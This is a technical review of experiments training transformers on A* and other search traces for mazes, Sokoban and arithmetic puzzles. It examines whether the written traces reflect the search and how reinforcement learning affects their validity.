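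Neither Valmeekam and colleagues nor Puduppully and colleagues ran the obvious control, which is to train on the same mazes with each trace replaced by one token repeated to the same length. Puduppully and colleagues did run a version of the swap in which each problem got a trace with the same number of operations as its own, so harder problems had more room. That model scored 81.4% on average and 19.2% at 15 operations, about the same as with random swaps. On iGSM, at least, the extra room doesn't seem to help.

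Valmeekam and colleagues offer a broader suggestion, that intermediate tokens work as a "prompt augmentation". For a task T there may be some added text PA that makes a correct solution more likely:

P(solution correct | T + PA) > P(solution correct | T).

The added text needn't mean anything to a human reader. For swapped traces, though, this suggestion is hard to distinguish from the idea that the trace is filler. Training never rewards the model for fitting the trace to the maze, so if the added text helps, any typical trace should help. An experimenter could test this on the existing models by pasting the same trace into every response and letting the model write the plan.

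### Help during training

The traces might instead help during training and contribute little or nothing when the model answers. They could act as a regulariser, which is anything that keeps a network from fitting the peculiarities of its training examples. At the batch size of 8 given in the 2025 version, a model trained on 50,000 mazes saw each one about 15 times, which gives a solution-only model plenty of opportunity to memorise plans. Swapped traces make up most of each sequence, so most of the training signal would come from tokens outside the plans.

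Predicting another maze's trace could also teach the network facts about grids, such as which cells are adjacent and how far each is from the goal. A network trained on plans alone would have to learn the same facts from far fewer tokens.

Putting the irrelevant trace after the plan would distinguish these explanations from hidden computation. The network would still train on the same tokens, but it would finish the plan before writing the trace, so any remaining benefit would have to come from training. To isolate regularisation, one could train the solution-only model on a new maze each time, so that it had nothing to memorise. Valmeekam and colleagues report neither control for their mazes.

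The iGSM experiment is close to the fresh-problem control, though in a different domain. Its generator made new problems throughout training, about 51 million over 100,000 steps of 512 problems each, and the swapped traces brought no benefit. We would expect this if swapped traces mainly prevent memorisation, but iGSM also differs from the mazes in other ways.

### Mazes may not need step-by-step search

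Finding a path doesn't require expanding one cell at a time, as A* does. A network could work out which cells can reach each other within two moves, then combine those results to cover four moves, then eight. Seven rounds would cover 128 moves. Whether or not transformers do anything like this, the models of Nolte and colleagues and the solution-only Qwen3 can find long paths without writing a trace.

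In iGSM, the solution-only model solves 98% of problems with five operations but 25% of those with fifteen, so it evidently hasn't found a comparable shortcut. Puduppully and colleagues suggest that this explains the different results. The unfamiliar mazes have different layouts but the same grid size, whereas harder iGSM problems require more steps in sequence.

Their explanation predicts that swapped-trace models should also fail on mazes that require enough dependent steps. Testing this would require sorting the models' successes by plan length and the number of junctions along the plan, much as Puduppully and colleagues sort theirs by number of operations. Valmeekam and colleagues instead break down the swapped-trace results by maze generator. Depth-first mazes, which have long corridors, are the hardest type for the Searchformer-style models, but they are also hard for the correct-trace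 model.

### An undertrained baseline?

The advantage of swapped traces over no traces might also have been smaller if the solution-only model had been trained better. Valmeekam and colleagues used an automatic search to choose training settings, but they list a single learning rate and weight decay for all their supervised training from scratch. Settings that suit sequences with a thousand or more tokens of trace may not suit short ones. With the same number of training steps, the solution-only model also learns from far fewer tokens.

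Tuning alone probably wouldn't close the gap. Nolte and colleagues' next-token model did badly on loop-free mazes even with a tuned learning rate, and solving most of them took a different training objective. So the score of 10.0% reflects how hard it is to learn to plan by next-token prediction, and training on swapped traces is one way around that difficulty. A fair comparison would tune each model separately and train it until its score stopped improving. The maze experiments control for initial weights and for the shuffle, but not for differences in tuning or training length.

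Explanations based on training fit the evidence best. Swapped traces helped a lot where the solution-only model had barely learned the task, but did not help in Qwen3 or iGSM, where the solution-only model had learned much of it. Extra room for computation should still have helped Qwen3 on depth-first mazes, since its solution-only version failed on more than a fifth of them. But the Qwen3 test was preliminary and used a different kind of trace, and without the filler control, hidden computation remains a serious possibility for the smaller networks.

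### Unnecessary doesn't mean unused

These experiments show that a transformer can benefit greatly from training on search traces even when the traces are unrelated to the problems. Kambhampati, Valmeekam and colleagues (2026) draw on such results in *Position* to argue against calling intermediate tokens "reasoning traces". Their claim covers only whether a reader can interpret the tokens, and they leave open how the tokens help the model.

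A model trained on correct traces may still use them, since it is a separate network from the one trained on swapped traces. The swapped-trace model had to learn to find the plan without the trace. A model trained on correct traces had an easier option, because the trace already contained most of the plan. The two can reach similar scores in different ways. On iGSM, the clean model beats the solution-only model by 74 points at 15 operations, which is hard to explain unless the clean model uses what it writes.

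Even so, Puduppully and colleagues found that 0.5% of the clean model's correct answers come with invalid traces at 15 operations, 7.5% at 20 and 31.6% at 23. Their networks do worse on hard problems than those of iGSM's creators, so a better-trained model might have a lower share. But doubling the training only reduced the last figure to about 29%.

Of the 750 invalid traces that accompany correct answers at 23 operations, 384 are readable and have correct arithmetic but don't follow from the problem. In 353 of those, the model used a wrong quantity that happened to give the right value, or made an error that a later multiplication by zero cancelled. In one case, from a different problem set, the model needed the number of cells in a cheetah's mitral valve and used the number in a gorilla's pericardium instead. The cheetah had no mitral valves, so the product was zero either way. In traces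 like these, the answer follows from the faulty steps, so the model could have got it by relying on every line. Most of the other 366 traces don't parse, and for those the final answer could have come from the trace or from somewhere else.

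## When a model writes a shorter search, has it found a better one?

Lehnert and colleagues trained a transformer to imitate A* on Sokoban puzzles, then produced Searchformer by retraining it on its own shortest successful traces, a procedure they call search dynamics bootstrapping. Searchformer's traces were about a quarter shorter than those of A*, and its plans were at least as good as before retraining. They therefore claim that it has found a more efficient way to search. But a trace only records a search, so it can get shorter without the search changing.

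### Keeping the shortest success

Bootstrapping started from the 45M model, which had learned from A* traces with random tie-breaking. A model trained this way writes different traces for the same puzzle, so there is something to select from. Each round had four steps:

1. Sample 32 responses to each of the 100,000 training puzzles.
2. Discard the responses that don't end in an optimal plan, and take the shortest of the rest.
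3. If it is shorter than the original A* sequence for that puzzle, put it in the new training set. Otherwise, keep the original.
4. Fine-tune the model on the new set for 10,000 steps.

Lehnert and colleagues ran three rounds, each starting from the latest model. The filter checks only the plan and the length, so a response that skips half the search but still ends in an optimal plan passes. Such responses may well occur, since Valmeekam and colleagues found correct plans after invalid traces in the original maze models.

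The table's first three columns of figures are from Lehnert and colleagues' 200 test puzzles. The last two are from Su and colleagues, who tested bootstrapped models on 1,000 puzzles and averaged the trace length over all 64 responses, including failures.

| Model | Solved | Optimal | Length ratio | Mean trace, all responses | Optimal, 3 in 64 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before bootstrapping | 92.5% | 90.8% | 0.919 | 3,600 tokens | 84.4% |
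| Round 1 | 95.5% | 93.5% | 1.062 | 3,785 tokens | 91.2% |
| Round 2 | 96.0% | 93.4% | 1.181 | 3,507 tokens | 91.5% |
| Round 3 | 95.5% | 93.7% | 1.343 | 3,283 tokens | 91.4% |

The gain in optimal plans, from 90.8% to 93.7%, is about six puzzles and only 1.3 standard errors, so it could be chance. The length ratio in Su and colleagues' last column rose by about six standard errors, which is better evidence that the model became more reliable.

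### What the length ratio measures

The improved length ratio (ILR) compares the model's traces with those of A*:

ILR = (1/n) Σᵢ tᵢ* / tᵢ,

where n is the number of puzzles counted, tᵢ* is the length of the A* trace for puzzle i in tokens, and tᵢ is the length of the shortest trace among the model's 64 responses. A value above 1 means that the model's traces are shorter. The ratios in the table count only puzzles for which the model found an optimal plan.

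Lehnert and colleagues also report that the final model's traces are 26.8% shorter than those of A*. This is compatible with a ratio of 1.343, which means the A* traces are 34.3% longer than the model's, and the model's are 1 − 1/1.343 = 25.5% shorter than those of A*.

The remaining difference comes from the averaging. The 26.8% figure is the reduction in average length, counting only responses with optimal plans and only puzzles that the model solved optimally both before and after bootstrapping. Long traces affect an average length more than short ones do, whereas the ILR gives every puzzle the same weight. Suppose A* uses 1,000 tokens for one puzzle and 4,000 for another, and the model uses 900 and 2,800. The average length falls by 26%, but the mean ratio of A*'s length to the model's is 1.27, which corresponds to a reduction of only 21%.

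The published ratios don't quite fit their definition. Lehnert and colleagues also report an ILR of 1.292 after round 3 for all solved puzzles, whether or not the solution was optimal. These include every optimally solved puzzle, whose shortest correct trace can't be longer than its shortest optimal one. The ratio for solved puzzles should therefore be at least 1.343 × 93.7/95.5 = 1.318, even if the other puzzles added nothing. Perhaps the calculation used average lengths instead of the shortest ones.

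In Su and colleagues' measurements, the ILR rose from 0.919 to 1.343, which suggests that successful traces became about 32% shorter, but the average length over all responses fell by only 9%. Failed searches could explain the difference if they stayed long or grew longer. Part of the apparent reduction could then be a selection effect. If long searches fail more often after bootstrapping, the successful ones will be shorter on average even if the model searches no more efficiently.

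### Three ways to save rows

A trace can become shorter because the model makes better choices. In the 3×3 maze from the first section, A* can finish in nine rows if it closes (0,0) before the tied cell (1,1). If it closes (1,1) first, it also creates (2,1) and needs at least ten rows. When A* breaks each tie by a coin toss, traces of 9, 10, 11 and 11 rows are equally likely, so the average is 10.25. A model that always wrote the nine-row trace would have an ILR of 1.14 and would still follow A* exactly.

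Better tie-breaking can save only a limited number of expansions. *Learning to Reason Efficiently with A∗ Post-Training* (Opedal, Re and colleagues, 2026) cites a 1985 result that A* with a consistent heuristic expands the fewest states of any algorithm with the same heuristic information. The 3×3 maze shows that this guarantee can't cover ties. A* must expand every state it can reach along a path whose f-values are all below the cost of the best plan, and only the states whose f-value equals that cost are optional.

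The Sokoban heuristic is consistent, because a push moves one box by one cell, but it is often far too low. In Lehnert and colleagues' printed example, it estimates 3 moves for a puzzle that takes 12. A* therefore has to work through the reachable states with f-values from 3 to 11 before the order it chooses among those with f = 12 can shorten the search. Skipping some of this work requires a better estimate. For example, a box in a corner can never come out, but the Manhattan distance ignores this, so A* keeps exploring positions that can't be solved. A network could learn from 100,000 puzzles to avoid them, or to close a promising state slightly before its turn. That would be a better search, although it would lose the guarantee of an optimal plan if the learned estimate were ever too high.

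The model can also leave steps out of the trace. In the nine-row trace, row 4 closes (0,1), and rows 5 and 6 create its two neighbours. A reader can infer from rows 5 and 6 that the search expanded (0,1), so deleting row 4 shortens the trace but not the search.

The network could also carry out several search steps within one forward pass and write only the result. If a trace went from (0,1) straight to the goal, the network would have had to find the cell in between without writing it down. Each pass has a fixed amount of computation, so this can work only if the original model left some of it unused.

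### Why lucky sampling isn't enough

Picking the shortest of 32 traces favors those that made lucky choices between tied states. If nothing about a puzzle indicated which tied state was better, the network could not learn to predict the lucky choices in the new training set, and it would keep choosing at random on new puzzles. But the successful traces were also shorter on puzzles outside the training set. Unless the selection effect accounts for the whole reduction, the network must have learned something that the short traces have in common.

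The tie-breaking rule could be simple, such as taking the tied state with the lowest h. In the 3×3 maze, that rule always picks the goal over (1,1) and lowers the average from 10.25 rows to 9.5. Getting nine rows every time requires using the map, because (0,0) and (1,1) have the same g and h, and only the walls show that (1,1) has an extra neighbour to create.

The short traces could equally be alike in which rows they omit. The network might also have learned a typical trace length. *Performative Thinking?* (2025) reports that in transformers trained on A* traces, trace length follows problem difficulty on familiar kinds of problem but not on structurally different ones. According to Kambhampati and colleagues, such models often write extremely long traces for unfamiliar problems that A* would solve with very little work, sometimes until they run out of context. They suggest that methods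 for shortening a model's reasoning mostly fit it more closely to one distribution of problems. Lehnert and colleagues tested Searchformer only on puzzles from the generator that produced its training data, so their results don't rule out that it learned a typical length.

### Deleting rows on purpose

Su and colleagues built the omissions into Dualformer's training data. Each time a training example comes up, they randomly either keep the whole trace or shorten it at one of four levels. The table applies these levels to the nine-row trace of five `create` rows and four `close` rows.

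| Level | What remains | Tokens of trace | Probability, mazes | Probability, Sokoban |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Complete | All nine rows | 45 | 45% | 70% |
| 1 | `create` rows only | 25 | 16.7% | 5% |
| 2 | `create` rows without their costs | 15 | 16.7% | 10% |
| 3 | The same, with 30% of the rows deleted at random | 10.5 on average | 16.7% | 10% |
| 4 | No trace | 0 | 5% | 5% |

The experimenter can control whether Dualformer writes a trace by supplying the first token of its response. If that token is `plan`, the model writes the plan immediately (fast mode). If it is `create`, the model writes a trace first (slow mode). If neither is supplied, the model generates the first token itself (auto mode). The next table gives the share of problems with at least one optimal plan in 64 responses, and the average trace length.

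| Model | 30×30 mazes | Trace | Sokoban | Trace |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Solution-only | 30.0% | none | 86.8% | none |
| Dualformer, fast | 80.0% | none | 94.8% | none |
| Dualformer, auto | 96.6% | 617 tokens | 94.0% | 494 tokens |
| Dualformer, slow | 97.6% | 854 tokens | 94.5% | 1,482 tokens |
| Trace-trained | 93.3% | 1,538 tokens | 92.9% | 3,600 tokens |

For Dualformer's fast mode on Sokoban, Su and colleagues print an optimal rate of 97.3% and a solved rate of 94.8%. A model can't solve more puzzles optimally than it solves at all, so we assume they swapped the two columns. If so, Dualformer does as well on Sokoban without a trace as with one.

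Fast mode is the best evidence here that the network can find paths internally, without writing a trace. Dualformer trained on each maze about 64 times, and only about three of those times without any trace. The solution-only model trained on the bare plan every time, yet it found an optimal plan for far fewer mazes than Dualformer did in fast mode. Learning to write traces evidently helps Dualformer find paths even when it writes none.

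Su and colleagues also trained models without deleting rows, using a mixture of complete traces and bare plans. With 10% bare plans, the model scored 76.9% on 30×30 mazes in fast mode and 97.7% in slow mode, close to Dualformer on both. But its traces averaged 1,720 tokens, slightly more than those of the ordinary trace-trained model. In these mazes, the partial deletions therefore shortened the traces but contributed little to accuracy.

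However, copying the mix of training traces can't explain all of the shortening in Sokoban. Of the Sokoban examples with any trace, 74% had a complete one. Even if the model wrote nothing in the remaining cases, the average would fall by only 26%, but Dualformer's traces are 59% shorter than the trace-trained model's. Some of the difference may come from long, failed searches, which raise the trace-trained model's average.

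Opedal and colleagues show that a trace can omit expansions and remain checkable. They trained language models of 1 to 3 billion parameters to prove statements with the help of A*. Their traces link each new conclusion to its premises and the rule that produced it, so a program can check the proof and work out which expansions it required, even without a row for each one. Searchformer's format lacks these links.

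Their results also suggest that a more efficient search isn't always better to learn from. On the dataset with the larger search space, models trained with an imperfect heuristic were more accurate on new problems than models trained with the true remaining cost, which should make A* explore less widely.

### Moving the search into hidden states

Other researchers try to remove the written steps altogether. *A Formal Comparison Between Chain of Thought and Latent Thought* (Xu and Sato, 2025) applies a method from *From Explicit CoT to Implicit CoT* (2024) to breadth-first search traces. The method deletes more and more of the intermediate tokens as training goes on.

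Their main contribution is theoretical. They represent a computation as a graph in which each node is a result that depends on earlier ones. A transformer that writes its steps can evaluate the graph one node at a time, in a number of steps proportional to the graph's size. If it instead feeds its internal vectors back into itself, it can evaluate all the nodes at the same depth together, so the number of rounds is proportional only to the depth. Breadth-first search suits this method because all the cells at a given distance from the start can be processed at once. Sixteen rounds are enough to reach a goal 16 moves away, however many cells the search covers.

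A saving like this would improve the search procedure, because the network would process in parallel the cells that A* handles one at a time. But the theorem shows only that a suitable network exists, and that network may grow with the problem. An ordinary transformer can fit a limited number of these rounds into one pass.

*Towards System 2 Reasoning in LLMs* (2025) interprets Searchformer's maze results to mean that models can internalise the search in small mazes, but fall behind models that write it out as the mazes grow. Dualformer's 80% in fast mode shows that changing the training data can raise this limit considerably.

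### Unnecessary or merely unwritten?

Replaying a short trace can show which kind of saving it contains. Su and colleagues print one of Dualformer's slow-mode responses, for a 15×15 maze with a 16-move plan. The trace has 47 `create` rows with costs and no `close` rows. Every cost is correct when checked by hand against the walls, and the rows appear in an order that A* could have produced. No `create` row is missing, but A* would also have written at least 37 `close` rows, so the printed trace is about 44% shorter than the full record of the same search.

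All of that saving comes from steps the model didn't write down. The search expands five cells that tie with the goal at f = 16 but aren't on the path, and these lead to eight `create` rows that a luckier A* run would have avoided. Most of the missing `close` rows are easy to restore, because the new neighbours show which cell the search has just expanded. But at least five of them are for dead ends that produced no new cells, so the model skipped those without leaving any sign in the text. This is a single example from a model whose training data often omitted `close` rows.

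Lehnert and colleagues publish no comparable replay for Searchformer. They report lengths and plan quality, which can't show whether the shorter traces come from better choices, omissions or hidden computation. The model may have discovered a new way to search, as they claim, but the evidence is weak because their filter favored all three ways of shortening a trace equally.

A simple first test would be to compute the shortest trace A* could write for each test puzzle if it broke every tie in the best way. If Searchformer's traces are no shorter than that, better tie-breaking could explain the whole reduction in length. If they are shorter, a program could replay them and classify the missing steps.

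| Missing step | What it indicates |
|---|---|
| A luckier A* run would also skip it | Unnecessary: the model chose better among ties |
| A later row depends on it | Unwritten: the model omitted it from the record or computed it internally |
| A* always needs it, but no later row depends on it | Either a better estimate than the heuristic or a gap in the search |

For steps of the last kind, the boards are small enough that an exhaustive solver could calculate whether the skipped state could have been part of an optimal plan. If Searchformer mostly skips unsolvable positions, such as those with a box stuck in a corner, and still explores promising ones with the same f-value, it has learned to search better than the A* it was trained on. If it skips both at similar rates, it is leaving out parts of the search indiscriminately, and its optimal plans must come partly from luck or from computation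 that the trace doesn't record.

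## What does training for correct answers do to the imitated search?

The bootstrapping that produced Searchformer selected traces partly for their length. Other experiments select responses mainly or only for correct answers. The model writes several responses to a problem, a program checks the answers, and further training makes the successful responses more likely. These models already imitate a search, so the results can show whether they keep doing so when training no longer grades the trace.

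### What the reward leaves open

In supervised training, every wrong token in a trace raises the loss. A reward for the answer depends on the trace only through the chance that a correct answer follows it. If training keeps just the correct responses to a problem x and fits them perfectly, the new probability of a trace t is

p_new(t | x) = p(t | x) · P(correct | x, t) / P(correct | x).

Training for correct answers reduces the search errors that lead to wrong answers. It doesn't change how often the model makes errors that have no effect on the answer, and it makes errors that tend to accompany correct answers more common.

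Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), the reinforcement learning method in most of these experiments, works in a similar way. It samples a group of responses to one problem and gives each response i the score

Aᵢ = (rᵢ − μ) / σ,

where rᵢ is its reward, and μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of the rewards in the group. If 12 out of 16 responses are correct, each correct one scores 0.58 and each wrong one −1.73. Every token in a response gets the same score. An illegal `close` row in a successful response therefore becomes more likely along with the plan, and a legal row in a failed response becomes less likely. Over many problems, legal rows gain only if they go together with success.

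### Stream of Search after further training

Gandhi and colleagues continued training their Countdown model, which had learned from twelve searches, in two ways. The first was STaR (Self-Taught Reasoner). The model generated traces for training problems until it had 100,000 that contained a correct solution, and the researchers fine-tuned the original model on those. The resulting model generated the traces for the next round. Accuracy on new puzzles stopped improving after three rounds, about 5 percentage points above the original 51.27%.

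The second method, Advantage-Induced Policy Alignment (APA), uses two extra copies of the model. One learns to predict the eventual reward from each point in the trace, which gives an "advantage" for each token, meaning how much better things went than expected. The other is a fixed reference model that keeps the trained model from drifting too far. For a token a after the text s, the loss is

(log π(a | s) − Adv(s, a)/λ − log π_ref(a | s))²,

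which is zero when π(a | s) = π_ref(a | s) · exp(Adv(s, a)/λ). A large λ keeps the model close to the reference. When accuracy on held-out problems stopped rising, after about 4,000 steps, Gandhi and colleagues replaced the reference with the current model, so that training could move it further. They did this three times, after which accuracy no longer improved. The total gain was about 6 points. The reward also took the length of the trace into account, so APA didn't train for correctness alone.

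Gandhi and colleagues then tested the improved models on two sets of 10,000 harder problems. The models solved about 36% of the training problems that the search had failed to solve during data generation, and about 4% of the problems that none of the twelve strategies can solve. The researchers see this as some evidence that the models discover new search strategies.

The 36% doesn't require a new strategy, because each training problem came with a trace from only one of the twelve searches, and one of the other eleven might have solved it. Some or all of the 4% could come from random departures from the solvers' rules. All twelve solvers fail on these problems because they prune the branches that lead to a solution, so an exact copy of any of them would score zero, but a model that departs from their rules at random will sometimes enter such a branch. If only one of a puzzle's 1,152 sequences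 of operations worked, a search that completed 46 sequences at random would find it 4% of the time. Running the twelve solvers with noise added to their heuristics would show how much of the 4% random departures can explain.

Training changes which states the models tend to visit, but this isn't clear evidence that they have learned a new search method. After either kind of training, the model visits more of the states favoured by the multiply heuristic, which is based on the distance to the target's factors. The APA model also overlaps less with the twelve solvers than the original model did. However, the overlap score depends partly on trace length, and the improved models find solutions after visiting fewer states, so they could score lower against every solver while following the same rules.

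Selection for correct answers would also change the mix of strategies. Suppose half of a model's traces use a strategy that solves 60% of puzzles and half use one that solves 50%. Three perfect rounds of STaR would raise the better strategy's share to 63% (0.6³ / (0.6³ + 0.5³) = 0.63), but overall accuracy would rise only 1.3 points, from 55% to 56.3%. To gain 5 or 6 points, a model would probably also have to match the strategy to the puzzle or make fewer mistakes. Gandhi and colleagues found fewer arithmetic errors after both kinds of training. Better arithmetic and a better choice among known strategies could plausibly account for most of the improvement.

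### Working known solutions into the search

STaR can't learn from problems that the model never solves. Moon, Park and Song (2024), in *Guided Stream of Search*, used known solutions as hints to address this. They first gave a Stream of Search model the opening steps of a correct solution and let it continue. On 200,000 training problems, it found a solution 72.8% of the time after one correct step and 92.1% after two. But traces that open with several correct steps are unlike the model's usual output. The average loss on successful traces rose from 0.11 with one step supplied to 0.35 with all three. Moon and colleagues feared that fine-tuning on such unlikely text would damage the model's ability to search.

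Their method therefore inserts the hints into the model's own failed searches. In the earlier puzzle with the numbers 2, 3 and 5 and the target 10, the solution goes through the state (5, 5). If the model has tried (3, 10) and then (5, 6) without success, the method replaces one of these states, say (5, 6), with (5, 5), deletes everything after it, and lets the model continue. The new trace contains a real dead end followed by a correct move. With four numbers, the method can repeat this for a second intermediate state.

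Moon and colleagues fine-tuned the model on the successful traces for three rounds, then applied proximal policy optimization (PPO), another reinforcement learning method. They estimated the expected reward only at the end of each line, instead of at every token, to make the reward easier to trace back through a long search. This added over 2 points of accuracy. The table compares the final results on new puzzles.

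| Training after imitation | Targets seen in training | New targets |
|---|---|---|
| PPO | 65.1% | 65.9% |
| PPO with a bonus for reaching states on a known solution | 66.0% | 66.5% |
| Guided traces, then PPO | 74.8% | 73.3% |

Fine-tuning on guided traces beat STaR by 7 points, and PPO added another 6. Running STaR before PPO made training more stable but left the final accuracy about the same.

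In a guided trace, the inserted move comes from the solution rather than a search rule. To predict such moves on new puzzles, the network has to learn something about the numbers that distinguishes good branches from bad ones, which amounts to a better heuristic. The lead over STaR suggests that the network does learn this. Part of the lead could come from harder training examples, because the hints produce successful traces for puzzles the model couldn't solve alone. Moon and colleagues report accuracy but don't compare the resulting searches with the original solvers, so their results don't show what the new heuristic is.

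### One long search or many short attempts

Reinforcement learning also changed the outcome of Qin and colleagues' comparison between a trace-trained model and repeated attempts by a solution-only model. They matched the two by the number of arithmetic operations, because matching by tokens would give the long search more computation. Attention compares each token with all earlier ones, so its computation grows with the square of the sequence length. Splitting n tokens into k equal attempts reduces the attention computation from n² to k(n/k)² = n²/k.

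The test used 200 new problems from each game, and the trace-trained model could write between 1,024 and 4,096 tokens. The solution-only model did better on Countdown, where its accuracy rose steadily with each doubling of computation, while the trace-trained model gained less and less from longer traces. The trace-trained model did better on Sudoku, but its lead narrowed as computation increased.

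Qin and colleagues attribute the difference largely to the depth of the search tree. Their Sudoku boards start with about 60 of the 81 cells empty, whereas a four-number Countdown puzzle takes three operations. If a model gets each uncertain choice right 80% of the time, a fresh attempt has a 51% chance of getting three choices right but only a 1.2% chance of getting twenty right. A model that backtracks can keep its correct choices and revise the wrong one.

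The traces also held the Countdown model back. When Qin and colleagues trained a model on depth-first traces that skipped one intermediate step, it performed about as well as the solution-only model. Writing every step evidently used computation the network didn't need for its search.

Qin and colleagues then applied GRPO to both Countdown models, using the same problems as in supervised training. The trace-trained model improved at every token budget, roughly matching the solution-only model's performance before GRPO. With 4,096 tokens, it solved nearly 70% of the test problems, compared with 57% for the depth-first search it had learned from. The standard error on 200 problems is about 3 points, so this difference is unlikely to be due to chance.

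This is stronger evidence for a changed search than the Stream of Search results, because the model had learned from a single strategy, depth-first search with the sum heuristic, and couldn't gain by switching to another. It beat that strategy by 13 points, so it must have found solutions that the strategy misses. The problems it solved within a given number of mistakes also became less similar to those that depth-first search solved. The change could still be simple, such as pruning less or trying the branches in a different order.

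GRPO raised the solution-only model's success rate on a single attempt to about 42%, but the model could already solve all of the problems it now solves within 64 attempts before GRPO. Training made the successful answers far more likely and the attempts less varied, so additional attempts helped little. Each solution-only response contains one attempt, and the reward reinforces whichever attempt works most often. A trace-trained model can try several different branches in one response and still receive the full reward, so the reward pushes it less toward a single approach.

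*Cognitive Behaviors that Enable Self-Improving Reasoners* (2025), which shares two authors with *Stream of Search*, names four behaviours that are useful for a model to have before reinforcement learning: checking results, backtracking, setting subgoals and working backwards from the goal. Models that initially lacked these behaviours made significant gains from reinforcement learning after a small amount of fine-tuning on them. The paper concludes that the behaviours are a cause of self-improvement, which fits Qin and colleagues' finding that the model with backtracking gained more consistently. However, neither result requires the individual steps to be valid. A model can habitually abandon one attempt and start another while still making illegal moves.

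### More correct plans, fewer valid traces

To test validity directly, Valmeekam and colleagues applied GRPO to their four maze models trained on 500,000 examples, two on correct traces and two on swapped ones. They trained each model on 10,000 new mazes of the same kind as its original training mazes, sampling 16 responses per maze. In the table, the first number is the share of test mazes with a correct plan, and the second is the share of those plans with a valid trace.

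| Training traces and mazes | Before GRPO | Checkpoint 70 | Checkpoint 140 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct, Wilson | 79.9% / 97.1% | 88.9% / 97.9% | 89.6% / 98.2% |
| Swapped, Wilson | 83.3% / 0% | 93.4% / 0% | 99.5% / 0% |
| Correct, Searchformer-style | 56.2% / 81.1% | 82.4% / 65.3% | 89.1% / 43.4% |
| Swapped, Searchformer-style | 89.1% / 0% | 96.9% / 0% | 98.5% / 0% |

All four models became more accurate. For the two trained on correct traces, trace validity stayed near 98% on Wilson mazes but fell by almost half on Searchformer-style mazes. Valmeekam and colleagues conclude that the improvement doesn't come mainly from the meaning a reader would expect the tokens to have.

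In the second case, multiplying the two numbers shows that correct plans with valid traces made up 45.6% of all responses before GRPO, 53.8% at checkpoint 70 and 38.7% at checkpoint 140. Correct plans with invalid traces rose from 10.6% to 28.6% and then to 50.4%. So the model at first got better at finding plans both with and without a valid trace. After checkpoint 70, correct plans with valid traces fell as a share of all responses, not just of correct plans, while accuracy kept rising.

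The kinds of error changed as well. Across all five maze types, the share of responses with malformed rows fell from 31% to 22%. A malformed trace may fail to reach a usable plan, which would explain why the reward discourages it. The share of responses whose first error was closing a cell that wasn't on the frontier rose from 18% to 40%. This error is also the most common in the swapped-trace models, which usually start from the wrong cell. But a model that ran a sound search and left out some `create` rows would make the same error. Valmeekam and colleagues' checker rejects a trace with one such omission just as it rejects the search of a different maze.

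A program could distinguish these cases by adding the missing `create` row and continuing the check. If the rest of the trace then passed, GRPO would have shortened the record without destroying the search. If the trace started in the wrong place or moved through walls, the model would probably be finding its plan some other way. The second case seems more likely if errors come early in the trace, but the published breakdown doesn't give their positions.

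### Why Wilson mazes were different

Valmeekam and colleagues don't explain why validity held up in one case and fell in the other. One likely reason is that GRPO had far fewer chances to reward an invalid trace in the Wilson model. Reinforcement learning can only strengthen what a model already produces, and before GRPO, only 2.3% of the Wilson model's responses combined a correct plan with an invalid trace. That is about 0.4 responses in a group of 16, compared with 1.7 for the Searchformer-style model.

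A simple model shows how this works. Suppose the network attempts a proper search with probability v and succeeds with probability a, and otherwise writes a loose trace and succeeds with probability b. Its expected reward is J = va + (1 − v)b. The pressure on its choice, measured as the slope of J with respect to the log-odds of v, is

v(1 − v)(a − b).

As long as proper searches succeed more often than other outputs, the reward makes them more likely. If v is close to 1, the network gets little practice at succeeding without proper search, so b stays low. With more practice, b can catch up with a. The reward then no longer reinforces proper search over the alternatives, and if b overtakes a, the reward makes proper search less likely.

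Valmeekam and colleagues' models trained on partly swapped traces help test this account because all of them used 50,000 Wilson mazes. The table gives shares of all responses before GRPO and at checkpoint 140, calculated from the reported accuracy and validity.

| Training traces | Correct plan, valid trace | Correct plan, invalid trace |
|---|---|---|
| 25% swapped | 54.9% → 75.8% | 9.8% → 6.7% |
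| 50% swapped | 50.2% → 64.7% | 11.6% → 23.2% |
| 75% swapped | 18.2% → 12.0% | 41.8% → 79.2% |

Validity can therefore fall on Wilson mazes too, if supervised training has taught the model to find plans without a valid trace. GRPO strengthened that ability more in models that had seen more swapped examples.

The starting shares can't fully explain the results. The Searchformer-style model began with 10.6% correct plans after invalid traces, between the first two models in this table, but ended with 50.4%. Loops in its mazes may explain the difference. A Wilson maze has only one route to the goal, so a mistake on that route is hard to recover from. A maze with loops can have several routes, and a plan that takes a detour still counts as correct. An unreliable trace might then do less damage, and the model could find more routes without relying on the trace.

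The success rates of the swapped-trace models support the same conclusion. Before GRPO, a swapped-trace model's success rate was 33 points higher than the correct-trace model's on Searchformer-style mazes, but only 3 points higher on Wilson mazes. The correct-trace model for Searchformer-style mazes therefore had more to gain by giving up a trace it often got wrong. GRPO raised its accuracy to 89.1%, which the swapped-trace model had reached with supervised training alone.

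The Wilson model could also have gained from such a change, since it levelled off at about 90% while the swapped-trace model reached 99.5%. It may have produced too few successful responses of the other kind to learn from. Differences between runs could also explain the result. The second Searchformer-style model seems to have had higher validity than the first, but Valmeekam and colleagues report GRPO for only one run of each type. Repeating GRPO from several starting models would show whether the kind of maze or the starting validity matters more.

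### Rewarding a valid trace as well

An experimenter can also make validity part of the reward. Kang, Teh and Lee (2026) did this in *LinTree*, which compares two ways of writing the same search. In both formats, each row gives a move and the state it leads to. In one format, every state is also numbered, and each row identifies the state the move starts from. The A* traces lack these parent links, and without them a model has to work out which branch it has returned to.

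Kang and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen3-0.6B, a small pretrained language model, on 20,000 searches for each of three tasks, then applied GRPO on another 20,000 problems. The tasks were rearranging stacks of blocks (Blocks World), finding a path on a 10×10 grid, and Sokoban with two boxes. The searches were best-first, which means that they always expanded the most promising state according to a heuristic. A response earned nothing unless its trace was valid and its plan correct. Otherwise, with N expansions, its reward was

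R = 1 − 0.005 · (1 + 0.99 + 0.99² + … + 0.99ᴺ⁻¹).

Fifty expansions cost about 0.2, and the total penalty can never exceed 0.5, so even a very long correct search beats a failed one.

| Task and training | Success without links | Success with links | Expansions without links | Expansions with links |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blocks World, supervised | 90.0% | 89.6% | 9.1 | 9.1 |
| Blocks World, after GRPO | 97.3% | 100.0% | 8.3 | 7.3 |
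| Grid, supervised | 90.6% | 95.2% | 15.4 | 15.6 |
| Grid, after GRPO | 94.9% | 100.0% | 14.8 | 14.3 |
| Sokoban, supervised | 74.8% | 85.6% | 68.2 | 73.3 |
| Sokoban, after GRPO | 85.9% | 89.6% | 63.5 | 52.8 |
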